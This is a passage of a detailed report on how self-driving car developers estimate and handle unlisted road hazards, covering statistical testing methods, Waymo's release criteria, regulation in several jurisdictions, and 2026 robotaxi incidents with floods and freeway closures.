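For example, suppose a fleet meets a hose in use once every 100,000 miles, and the developer will accept driving over one at most once every 100 million miles. The car may then fail at no more than one hose in 1,000. By the zero-event formula, 3,000 encounters without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. The rate of meeting hoses is also uncertain. If the developer is 97.5% confident in its upper limit for that rate, it needs 97.5% confidence from the encounters too to keep 95% overall, which takes about 3,700 encounters without a failure. Staff could stage these on a closed course,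 which is far more practical than driving 300 million miles, but the result applies to the road only if the staged hoses are as hard to handle as real ones.

Redundant sensors can also reduce the test driving needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that takes over in motorway traffic jams. In its simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the misses are independent, the car will fail to brake in an estimated 1.1 encounters per 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

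This hundredfold saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If all three fail together in one encounter in 1,000, perhaps in very heavy rain, the true failure rate is about 90 times the estimate. Redundant sensors also don't help if they detect the hose but the planner has no rule for it.

The table gives six of the other approaches and the main obstacle that Betschinske and colleagues found to each.

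| Approach | How it could save driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential testing | Engineers check the results as they arrive and need not restart after every event | The minimum distance is shorter only if the test would also reject most good systems |
| Bayesian statistics | Knowledge from earlier systems counts as evidence | No standard method turns that knowledge into a starting estimate |
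| Demanding routes | Cars drive where failures are likely, and engineers correct for this as in importance sampling | Nobody has shown how to make the correction for whole routes |
| Extreme value analysis | Engineers extrapolate from near misses to collisions | The result depends heavily on how they measure a near miss |
| Replaying recorded drives | New software drives through old recordings | New sensors usually need new recordings |
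| Scenario-based testing | Engineers test difficult situations directly | There is no agreed conversion from scenarios to miles |

None of the ten methods could fully replace road tests, but extreme value analysis is among the more promising for collisions. Studies that used it needed much less driving than the zero-event method requires. To apply it to a hose, however, engineers would have to define what counts as nearly driving over one. Replay partly solves the problem of software updates, as long as the simulation is valid and the sensors stay the same.

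Zhao and colleagues show that the choice between testing scenarios and driving ordinary miles depends on which situations expose the car's faults. Suppose a developer divides its tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, and the car has a single fault that appears in only one of them. Scenario-based testing is more likely than ordinary driving to expose the fault if that scenario makes up less than 1% of real driving, and less likely if it makes up more. Fire hoses appear in well under 1% of driving, so a developer should test them as a scenario.

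### How often new types turn up

A fleet's log of unusual events contains information about events it has not yet recorded. The Good–Turing estimate extracts some of it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, according to Wikipedia's *Good–Turing frequency estimation*. In the notation of *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the probability that the next event is of a new type is about

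Φ₁ / *n*

where Φ₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the total number of events.

Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and 300 of them are of types it has seen only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 300 / 2,000, or 15%. This is because an event removed at random from the log would have a 15% chance of being the only one of its type, and the next event on the road is about as likely to be of a type not yet in the log. The fleet meets 20 unusual events per 100,000 miles, so about three of those it meets in the next 100,000 miles will be of new types.

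Many new types will be harmless. If a car meets three new types per 100,000 miles and mishandles 2% of them, it will mishandle about six in 10 million miles. A developer could add this figure to the risk it has calculated for the scenarios on its list, because that calculation leaves out unlisted ones.

The estimate applies to the next stretch of driving and should fall as the fleet meets more types. The related Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new types will turn up in further driving, but it can become unstable once the additional driving exceeds the original amount. The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number of types still unseen, Φ₁² / 2Φ₂, where Φ₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If Φ₂ is 120, at least 375 types remain. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample may by chance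 contain no types seen once, which would make the list look complete.

Events on the road are also less independent than the method assumes. For example, most of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco power cut had a single cause. Adding 1,593 events of one type to the example log would reduce the Good–Turing share from 15% to about 8%, even though the developer would have learned about only one more type. A burst of identical events would not change the rate per mile, which is the number of types seen once divided by the distance, or 300 in 10 million miles.

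Engineers also have to decide what counts as a type. If they log every fire hose under one heading, ten hoses are ten sightings of one type. If they separate flat hoses from those filled with water, and day from night, some types will have been seen only once and the estimate rises. The estimate excludes subtle cases that the car fails to recognise, because they never enter the log.

No developer appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for its fleet. Betschinske and colleagues mention a method, which researchers have applied to driving data, for calculating the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared. For example, a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios has a 5% chance of being absent from 30,000 recorded ones. They add that more data may never complete the list of scenario types if the developer collects it badly, for instance by never driving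 at night.

Waymo's review of events from road testing, described earlier, comes closest to a direct measurement. Its scenario library did not cover 25% of the events, with a statistical margin of about four percentage points. Good–Turing is designed to estimate this quantity, the share of events that fall outside the list. However, the figure applies only to simulated collisions and to a library that Waymo has since extended.

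### Estimating from two lists

Before a fleet has driven at all, a developer can estimate how many hazards remain unfound by comparing lists from two teams that worked separately. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch carry marks. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that software engineers adopted the method to estimate how many defects their inspectors had missed and to decide whether to inspect again.

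Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, the total must be 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams listed 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the margin of error on the total is about 10 either way, so the number unfound could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20.

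The calculation assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the teams have similar training, because they notice the same things. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 60 are obvious to car engineers and 40 are known only to people who work at fires. Two teams of engineers find 40 and 30 of the obvious ones, with 20 in common. The formula again gives a total of 60, which would leave 10 to find. In fact 50 remain, including all 40 that the engineers didn't know about.

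A large overlap can therefore mean either that the lists are nearly complete or that the teams share the same blind spots. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute had equally expert teams carry out separate hazard studies of the same industrial units and found an overlap of 80%. If each team had listed 50 hazards, with 40 in common, the formula would give an estimate of only two or three unfound hazards.

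The risks found by the two London hospital teams described earlier overlapped much less. The teams found 61 and 72 risks, with 17 full matches, which gives an estimated total of about 258, with 142 still unfound. Counting the 11 partial matches as well reduces the total to 157 and the number unfound to 52. The estimated number unfound therefore changes almost threefold depending on what counts as the same risk. The teams' different methods probably also made the estimates too high.

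Pairing engineers with firefighters to list hazards for a robotaxi would probably also make the estimate too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, and the combined list would be longer. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared such estimates with the actual number of defects remaining. For road hazards, that comparison would take years of driving, so developers should treat an estimate from two similar teams as a minimum.

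### Koopman's argument about heavy tails

None of these estimates shows whether finding and fixing hazards one at a time will ever make a car safe enough. Koopman's 2018 slides give two examples that look the same at the start of testing, each with one dangerous surprise every million miles. In both, the developer drives a billion miles and fixes every surprise it meets. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate for each.

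| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if all the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |
| Share of future surprises that will be new | Almost 0% | About 99% |

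In the second example, the developer has fixed about 1,000 problems and the car is hardly any safer. Very many rare events together make up a large part of the risk, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that, for developers following ISO 21448, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost too much, even if the car handles all the known ones. The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two cases using only the log.

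One reply is that a single fix can remove many kinds of surprise. A rule against driving over hoses, for instance, should work on any street. If each of the 1,000 fixes resolved 50 kinds, half of the 100,000 kinds would disappear and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but he doubts it will be enough. Fixes can also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites the attempt to train Waymo's cars on Austin's school buses, which did not solve the problem.

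The school bus cases also suggest that rare surprises are not yet the main difficulty. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps involve relatively common situations, and the US road safety regulator has made the same point about emergency scenes. Developers can reduce risk considerably by improving how their cars handle these situations, however heavy the tail of rare hazards is. Koopman's argument matters most for the risk that remains afterwards.

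Some evidence of heavy tails comes from conventional software. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They argue that a developer gains little from a test method that finds only such bugs, and more from fixing a few that cause a failure every five years. That is a good reason to fix frequent problems first, but the rare ones could still add up to a large risk.

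Fleet data do not settle the question either. Zhao and colleagues list several analyses of disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the system gives up control. One found a falling rate in California's records, which suggests that the cars were becoming more reliable. But even with a heavy tail, the rate would fall at first, while developers were fixing the common problems. Zhao and colleagues also warn that models that extrapolate such trends can occasionally be seriously wrong. Developers could learn more by calculating from their own logs whether the share of unusual events that are of a new type keeps falling as their fleets drive more miles.

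Koopman thinks the industry has in effect already accepted that it cannot train for every rare event, since robotaxi companies rely on remote staff when a car's confidence is low. Remote help could reduce the risk from unlisted hazards, but only if the car detects that it needs help. Koopman notes that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car that misclassifies a fire hose full of water as flat debris may therefore not request help.

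## Deciding that a car may drive, and planning for what was missed

Developers have to decide whether the car may carry passengers, and on which streets, even though their list of hazards is incomplete. They can weigh the listed hazards one at a time. For the rest, they depend on defences that work even if nobody has identified the hazard.

### From the list to a decision

Suppose a firefighter has told a developer about fire hoses, and tests show that the developer's car drives over one hose in 50. The developer can change the software, narrow the operational design domain (ODD), add an operating rule, or accept the risk and record its reasons.

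Narrowing the ODD works well for hazards tied to a particular place, time or kind of weather. For example, a car that never drives in heavy rain will meet few flooded roads. But narrowing the ODD does little about fire hoses, because a building can catch fire on any street at any hour. An operating rule works better for hoses. For example, fleet staff could keep cars away from every street where dispatchers have reported a fire.

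The table compares the remaining options for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and would otherwise meet a hose in use once every 100,000 miles, or 2,080 times a year. It assumes that the operating rule prevents three-quarters of these encounters and that new software fails at one hose in 1,000.

| Decision | Hoses driven over per year |
|---|---|
| Accept the risk | About 42 |
| Add the operating rule | About 10 |
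| Change the software | About 2 |
| Do both | About 0.5 |

The last figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the two measures fail independently. The rule will mostly miss hoses that a crew lays in the first minutes of a fire, before the dispatcher's message reaches the company. Some of those hoses are still flat, so the software is more likely to miss them too. In the worst case, the rule also misses every hose that the new software fails to handle, and adding it leaves the total at two a year.

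It can be reasonable to accept a risk for a short time, such as while engineers finish a software change. The record should then show who accepted the risk, what evidence they relied on, and what would reopen the decision, such as a single report of a burst hose.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Developers record such decisions in a safety case. The California DMV's testing rules, *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, define a safety case as a structured argument supported by a body of relevant evidence. Developers start with a broad claim, such as "the car does not pose an unreasonable risk", and split it into narrower claims until each is small enough to test.

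One of the narrower claims might be that the car drives over no more than one uncovered hose in 1,000. The evidence could be the 3,000 staged encounters calculated earlier and an argument that the staged hoses were as hard to detect as real ones. A reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, if staff filled every staged hose with water before the car arrived, the tests don't show how the car handles flat hoses, and the developer has to run more tests or weaken the claim.

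UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first appeared in 2020, with Philip Koopman as its main author. It lists topics and common oversights that a safety case has to address, and an independent assessor checks the result. It sets no pass mark or test distance. Developers cannot supply separate evidence for each hazard they have not identified, so the standard relies heavily on feedback from the road. Developers choose safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

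For example, the fleet might drive over two of the first 100 hoses it meets. If the claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 were true, the chance of two or more failures would be only about 0.5%, so the developer should stop relying on that claim. Another indicator could count events that fit no type on the developer's list, but both indicators depend on somebody noticing the events.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

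*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo reviews each new version of its system against twelve criteria to decide whether to release it. Waymo's accompanying announcement, *Safe to Deploy*, says the paper is the first time any autonomous vehicle company has published its safety processes in such detail.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
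|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether analysts have worked through hazards from faults, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible attacks are and how much harm they could do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver in the scenario library |
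| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how well Waymo has covered them |
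| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug's worst plausible outcome, cause and novelty |
| 11. Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
| 12. Field safety | New sources of risk that appear in service |

Criterion 9 deals most directly with unseen hazards. It includes judging how well Waymo can shrink the set of unknown scenarios with high injury potential. Favarò and colleagues give the example of the rate at which new ones turn up. This resembles the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, although they do not name a formula. The restriction to high injury potential could exclude a burst hose or a blocked ambulance.

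Criteria 11 and 12 are broader. Under criterion 11, staff compare what the car should do with what it does on the road or in simulation. If a risk remains above "very low" after they try to reduce it, it becomes an escalated issue with a deadline, and someone must review and approve it. Under criterion 12, staff watch the fleet for risks that nobody has accepted and can suspend all or part of the service. Criterion 6 covers some harm without a collision, including delays to other vehicles, but its published wording does not distinguish delays to a fire engine from delays to a delivery van.

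#### Who decides

At Waymo, each method has an owner who reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before each review and makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

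The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can leave denser fog out of the ODD, cap the fleet's mileage, allow fewer miles in a city with more uncertain weather, or introduce the software to a few cars at a time. A phased launch limits harm better than it finds rare faults. If a fault in the new software causes one dangerous event every million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about four events in that time, but a one-week trial on a twentieth of the fleet would have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault.

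A team that did not develop or carry out the methods writes Waymo's safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This separation is useful, but everyone involved works for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can judge whether the criteria cover the right subjects but not how strict they are.

### How Aurora and BMW compare

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case. Its main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe, which it supports by arguing that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Hazards the vehicles have not yet met fall mostly under continuous improvement and resilience. The public version shows how the claims fit together, while Waymo's paper explains more about how a release gets approved. Outsiders cannot use either document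 to trace a single hazard, such as a hose, from its discovery to the resulting decision.

BMW and Waymo disagree about how far risk can be quantified. Werling and colleagues describe how BMW estimated the residual risk of its traffic-jam system by simulating hazard scenarios many times with uncertain inputs, then checked which uncertainties affected the total most. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one figure, so Waymo uses both numbers and judgement.

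The difference in ODD explains much of this. BMW's system drives at no more than 60 km/h, with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. Its engineers can list most of the hazards that matter under those conditions, though their risk total still leaves out any they missed. A robotaxi in a city meets a far wider range of situations, so a single risk figure would seem more precise than it is.

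### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

A car can respond to a hazard that nobody has named if its software detects that something is unusual. Engineers can train several neural networks separately and give them the same camera image. The networks' outputs tend to match for familiar things, so a mismatch suggests that the image contains something unfamiliar. Software can also measure how much a scene differs from the training data, or check whether the lidar detects something solid where the camera network classifies the road as empty.

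These methods produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the car reacts. A low threshold catches more strange scenes but causes more false alarms. Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous unfamiliar scene once every 10,000 miles, and the detector catches 95% of these scenes but raises a false alarm every 100 miles. More than 99% of its alarms would be false. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have 40,000 false alarms. If each stopped a car for one minute, cars would stand still needlessly for a total of about 667 hours a week.

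A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate per mile on ordinary streets. Waymo's twelve criteria do not include a separate measure of either rate, although the company may test them under its system requirements.

Slowing down does less harm than stopping when the alarm is false. A car that responds after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 15 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing also gives the car more time to observe the object. On a fast road, however, slowing sharply is itself dangerous.

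Detectors of this kind are better at flagging obvious hazards, such as the sofa in the fast lane, than subtle ones. At the level crossing described earlier, the van, the rails and the queue are all familiar, so the score may stay low while the car pulls out onto the track. An officer waving traffic through a red light may also look like an ordinary pedestrian.

### Places where a car must not stop

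When a car cannot continue, it usually stops in a minimal risk condition. California's rules and Texas's 2025 law on driverless vehicles, *S.B. No. 2807*, define that condition in much the same way as the EU does.

A car that stops across the exit of a fire station can meet all these definitions and still block the engines inside. A human driver who had stopped there by mistake would move when the doors opened, but a driverless car might wait for remote staff, delaying the crew on its way to the fire.

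Developers can mark fire stations, hospital entrances, hydrants and level crossings on the map as places where the car must not stop. The planner then has to check that the car can leave such a place before it enters. If something fails halfway across, creeping another ten metres may be safer than stopping at once. But the map will not show a street that firefighters have just begun to use as their command post.

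Moving on after a stop can be worse than staying put. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Neither always staying stopped nor always clearing the lane is a safe rule for a car that has misunderstood its surroundings.

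### Remote staff and fleet-wide restrictions

A remote assistant can supply some of that missing understanding. The car sends images and a question, and the assistant gives advice, approves a path or sets a new goal, but usually does not steer the car. This works for hazards nobody has listed, provided the car requests help and the assistant recognises the danger on a screen.

Outsiders know little about how often remote assistants intervene. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff. In a letter to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Markey (2026) wrote that the companies refused to disclose this rate. The companies also had different standards for assistants' qualifications and for connection delays. Cars may fail to notice when they need help, so a low rate of intervention would not in itself be reassuring.

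Once staff know about a hazard, they can protect every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. They can close a street to the fleet, lower the cars' speed or suspend service in a city. In 2026, such restrictions covered flooded roads and freeways. California's new rules also let local emergency officials trigger a restriction by sending the company a message. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave and avoid the designated area (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

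Two minutes is fast for an organisation, but a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in that time. Officials also have to send the message, and they are busiest when a fire has just started. The restriction protects the crew from cars that would have arrived later, so the first few cars still need to recognise the scene themselves.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the main rules differ in whether they require a developer to show that it has searched for unseen hazards.

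| Rules | Evidence of a search | Plan for emergencies or later discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Implied by the safety case | Monitoring and reporting after launch |
| European Union | Partly: developers must derive scenarios from the ODD | Monitoring, reporting and safe interaction with emergency services |
| California | Invited in the safety case | Detailed plan, hotline and closure of areas |
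| Texas | No | Plan for emergency responders |
| NHTSA's national standard | Not settled | Not settled |

#### The United Nations and the European Union

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its global framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework requires a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risks. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on these and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

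That approach suits unseen hazards, since no authority can write a pass-or-fail test for a danger it has not thought of. It also makes assessors' work difficult, because one might accept an argument that the developer consulted firefighters, while another might ask what the firefighters said and which requirements changed as a result. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the global regulation mentions simulation, track tests and road tests, but no separate search for unknown hazards. The companion regulation on approving vehicles was still in its objection period in early December.

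The EU's 2022 rule is more specific about scenarios. It sets a minimum list and gives principles for deriving more from the ODD. Authorities test the vehicle and also audit the developer's safety management, so the developer has to show some systematic work beyond the official list. The developer could still miss the hose if its description of the ODD covers roads, weather and traffic but not what happens at a fire.

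#### California

California's rules of 28 April 2026 require a safety case for a permit. The developer must describe its evidence on the safety of the intended functionality. Its description of testing "may include" how the tests cover "unknown unsafe scenarios", so the state does not clearly require developers to search for them. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the California DMV to consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

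California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department asks for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, rather than all of the evidence, because the full evidence may be very long and highly technical. The department does not require a particular standard, so developers may choose whether to use UL 4600. According to Covington, some companies objected that the state's requirement went further than the definition in UL 4600, but the department rejected the objection.

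An ordinary robotaxi also needs 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it can carry the public commercially. This requirement is a weak check for rare hazards. If a fleet meets a hose once every 100,000 miles on average, it has a 37% chance of finishing the required 100,000 miles without meeting any.

The emergency rules are stricter. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, through staff who know the car's situation. This requirement is a direct response to problems such as the 53-minute call during San Francisco's power cut. It doesn't cover requests for help from the cars themselves, for which the state only requires companies to describe their response times. A car stopped in front of a hose may therefore still have to wait in a queue for help.

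Companies must also report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. They must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. This would capture several of the subtle cases that crash reports leave out. However, most of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut would not count, even if they delayed a fire crew, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

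The department can now also restrict a service without stopping it. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, it could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a test driver in the car. Regulators may act sooner on an early warning if they do not have to shut down the whole service.

#### Texas

Texas relies mainly on statements from the companies. To carry passengers or goods without a driver, a company has to state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It also has to give the state a plan that tells emergency workers how to contact its staff, recognise whether the system is engaged and remove the vehicle from the road. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) has to approve any complete application. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory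 Program* gives 28 May 2026 as the date from which companies needed this authorisation.

Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans from 16 companies, including Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. These plans help an officer deal with a car that is already in the way, but they do not show that the company has looked for the situations in which this happens or tried to prevent them.

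The state can restrict a vehicle that endangers the public, which the law defines as operating in a way that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Blocking an ambulance might meet that definition, but bursting a hose at a fire with nobody inside probably would not. Even if a vehicle meets the definition, the company first gets a reasonable period to correct the problem. The law also bars cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

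#### NHTSA

Federal requirements are less settled. NHTSA has long invited developers to publish voluntary safety assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after its letter about emergency scenes, it announced work on the first national performance standard for autonomous vehicles. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to the engineering society SAE will support the work. NHTSA is also revising its guidance on emergency responders, safety management systems and remote assistance.

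A performance standard could require a car to stop for a hose on a test track. That would be an improvement, but it would cover only the hazards listed in the standard. To address the rest, NHTSA would also have to require evidence of how developers search for them. Transport Secretary Sean Duffy took a step toward this in July, when he asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory.

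An emergency-response bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would create a national version of the 30-second hotline and two-minute avoidance order. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support responders. Those standards could improve how the cars behave at fires, but the bill's other requirements concern plans and communication.

### Sharing hazards between companies

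A company could warn its competitors about a hazard without revealing much by sharing a functional scenario, such as "An empty hose lies behind a stopped car and fills with water as the car reverses." That description is useful, and it contains no software, sensor data or personal information. Each company could then work out its own ranges of speed, light and distance.

Companies still have reasons to keep such scenarios to themselves. A good library of scenarios takes years to build and gives its owner an advantage when it expands to another city. A written warning also proves that the company knew about the hazard, which could hurt it in court if one of its cars later injured someone. And some failures depend on a particular sensor or software version, so a competitor that receives the scenario may spend time on a problem its cars do not have.

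Confidentiality also limits what companies can learn through the authorities, as with Waymo's account to Austin of the shooting and its data on the power cut. Covington reports that commenters on California's new rules even worried about letting outside experts review their safety cases. The department promised to protect the material through contracts. That may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but it doesn't help other developers.

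Compulsory reports are therefore an important way for people outside a company to learn about the hazards its cars have met. Developers reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the Assembly's briefing, but those reports cover only crashes. California's new reports on stranded cars will fill part of the gap if the state publishes enough detail about each scene.

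Aviation has a scheme for reporting more than crashes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed identifying details and published the lessons. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, people have less to fear when they report a mistake to it. Duffy's letter to Congress also called for national data-sharing on autonomous vehicles. Such a scheme would cover the fire hose incident only if it accepted reports of events in which the car hit nobody and its own records showed nothing wrong.

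## Hazards that reached the road anyway

Outsiders learn about missed hazards mainly from news coverage and recall reports. A US company that finds a safety defect must send the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, a chronology of events and a description of the remedy, which NHTSA publishes. Recalled robotaxis seldom have to go to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars, so it can change their software or restrict where they drive, sometimes before it files the report.

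Handling of a hazard can fail at several stages. The developer may never have listed the hazard, or may have listed it without testing the car on it. On the road, the car may fail to recognise the hazard, or recognise it and respond wrongly. The developer may then fix the problem incompletely. Recall reports describe what the car did and what the company changed, so they are good evidence of wrong responses and incomplete fixes. They almost never include what the company had listed or tested beforehand, which can't be safely inferred from the failure itself.

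### Flood water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo did not mention this in its account. The same day, Waymo restricted its fleet at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered all 3,791 driving systems in cars that could drive without a human.

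Almost anyone could have predicted this hazard. The US weather service has told drivers for more than 20 years to turn round at flooded roads, and San Antonio lies in a region that Texans call Flash Flood Alley. The car's sensors detected the water, so the error was in how the car responded, not in mistaking brown water for asphalt.

Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The software may have been balancing the danger of the water against the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped abruptly on a fast road. Slowing down does not help much in water deep enough to float a car. With the response time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 50 metres to stop from 40 mph, but Waymo did not report how far away the water was when the car detected it.

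Waymo's first remedy for cars driving onto flooded roads used weather controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to amend its report because the company had not supplied a final remedy.

Nine days later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo said such alerts were only one of its inputs, but that the storm was rapid and unpredicted. A videographer for the local newspaper was riding in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first pulled over into a flooded church car park, then drove into a flooded road at normal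 speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the deeper of two lanes while other cars got through in the shallower one.

If the passenger's account is right, the car in the second incident did not slow down, unlike cars showing the defect in the recall. It may not have detected the water at all. Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that the company suspended service in six cities after that week's storms. AJC also asked how the cars would respond to a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. Burst mains are a weakness of the interim remedy because they can flood a street on a dry day.

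By November, Waymo's cars were making the opposite mistake. On the 18th, water came up through manholes on San Francisco's Oak Street and flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over more than ten times in 90 minutes and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. Human drivers had trouble too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in the water.

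Stopping is a much safer error, and it may have prevented a repeat of San Antonio. But the car also has to tell shallow water from deep, or it will stop for every flood and block a route that others need. It is not public whether the cautious behaviour in November came from the recall.

### The flooded street in Waymo's simulation

Waymo announced its world model three months before the recall report, with generated scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac. The car in San Antonio drove into the water ten weeks after the announcement. These events alone do not show that Waymo had simulated the hazard and still missed it.

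The comparison shows only that people at Waymo had thought of a flooded street and could generate sensor data for one. They did not say whether they had tested the driving software in that scene, or what it did there. The scene's appearance in an announcement also does not establish that flooding was in the scenario library, with a response that each release had to produce.

The two roads also differ in speed. A car enters a cul-de-sac slowly, can stop within a few metres and is unlikely to have fast traffic behind it. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, so the same software might have passed a test in the cul-de-sac and failed in San Antonio. To catch the failure, engineers would have had to treat the flood as a logical scenario, vary the approach speed up to at least 40 mph, and specify that the car must stop before water it might not be able to cross.

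The match also looks more significant in hindsight than it is. Waymo showed 14 rare scenes, and one of them resembles a later failure. If the company used generated scenes to find and fix other failures, outsiders would not have heard about them. The case is therefore poor evidence against world models, but it is better evidence that imagining a hazard is a small part of the work, and that developers still have to decide what the car should do and check that it does so across the whole range of speeds.

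### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks on freeways came back after two rounds of corrections.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 systems and updated the software in June |
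| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California | |
| 10 November | A car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
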